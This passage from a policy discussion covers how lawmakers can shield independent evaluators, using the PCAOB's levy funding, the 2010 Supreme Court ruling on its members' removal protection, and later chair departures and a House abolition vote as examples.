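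Lawmakers can give evaluators some protection through measures such as fixed terms, a duty to publish, and funding from an industry levy instead of a yearly vote. The PCAOB has its own levy, but the SEC approves its budget. Congress also protected the board's members from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, soon after a change of president, and the next chair left in 2025 after another change, reportedly at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The House of Representatives also voted that year to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal.
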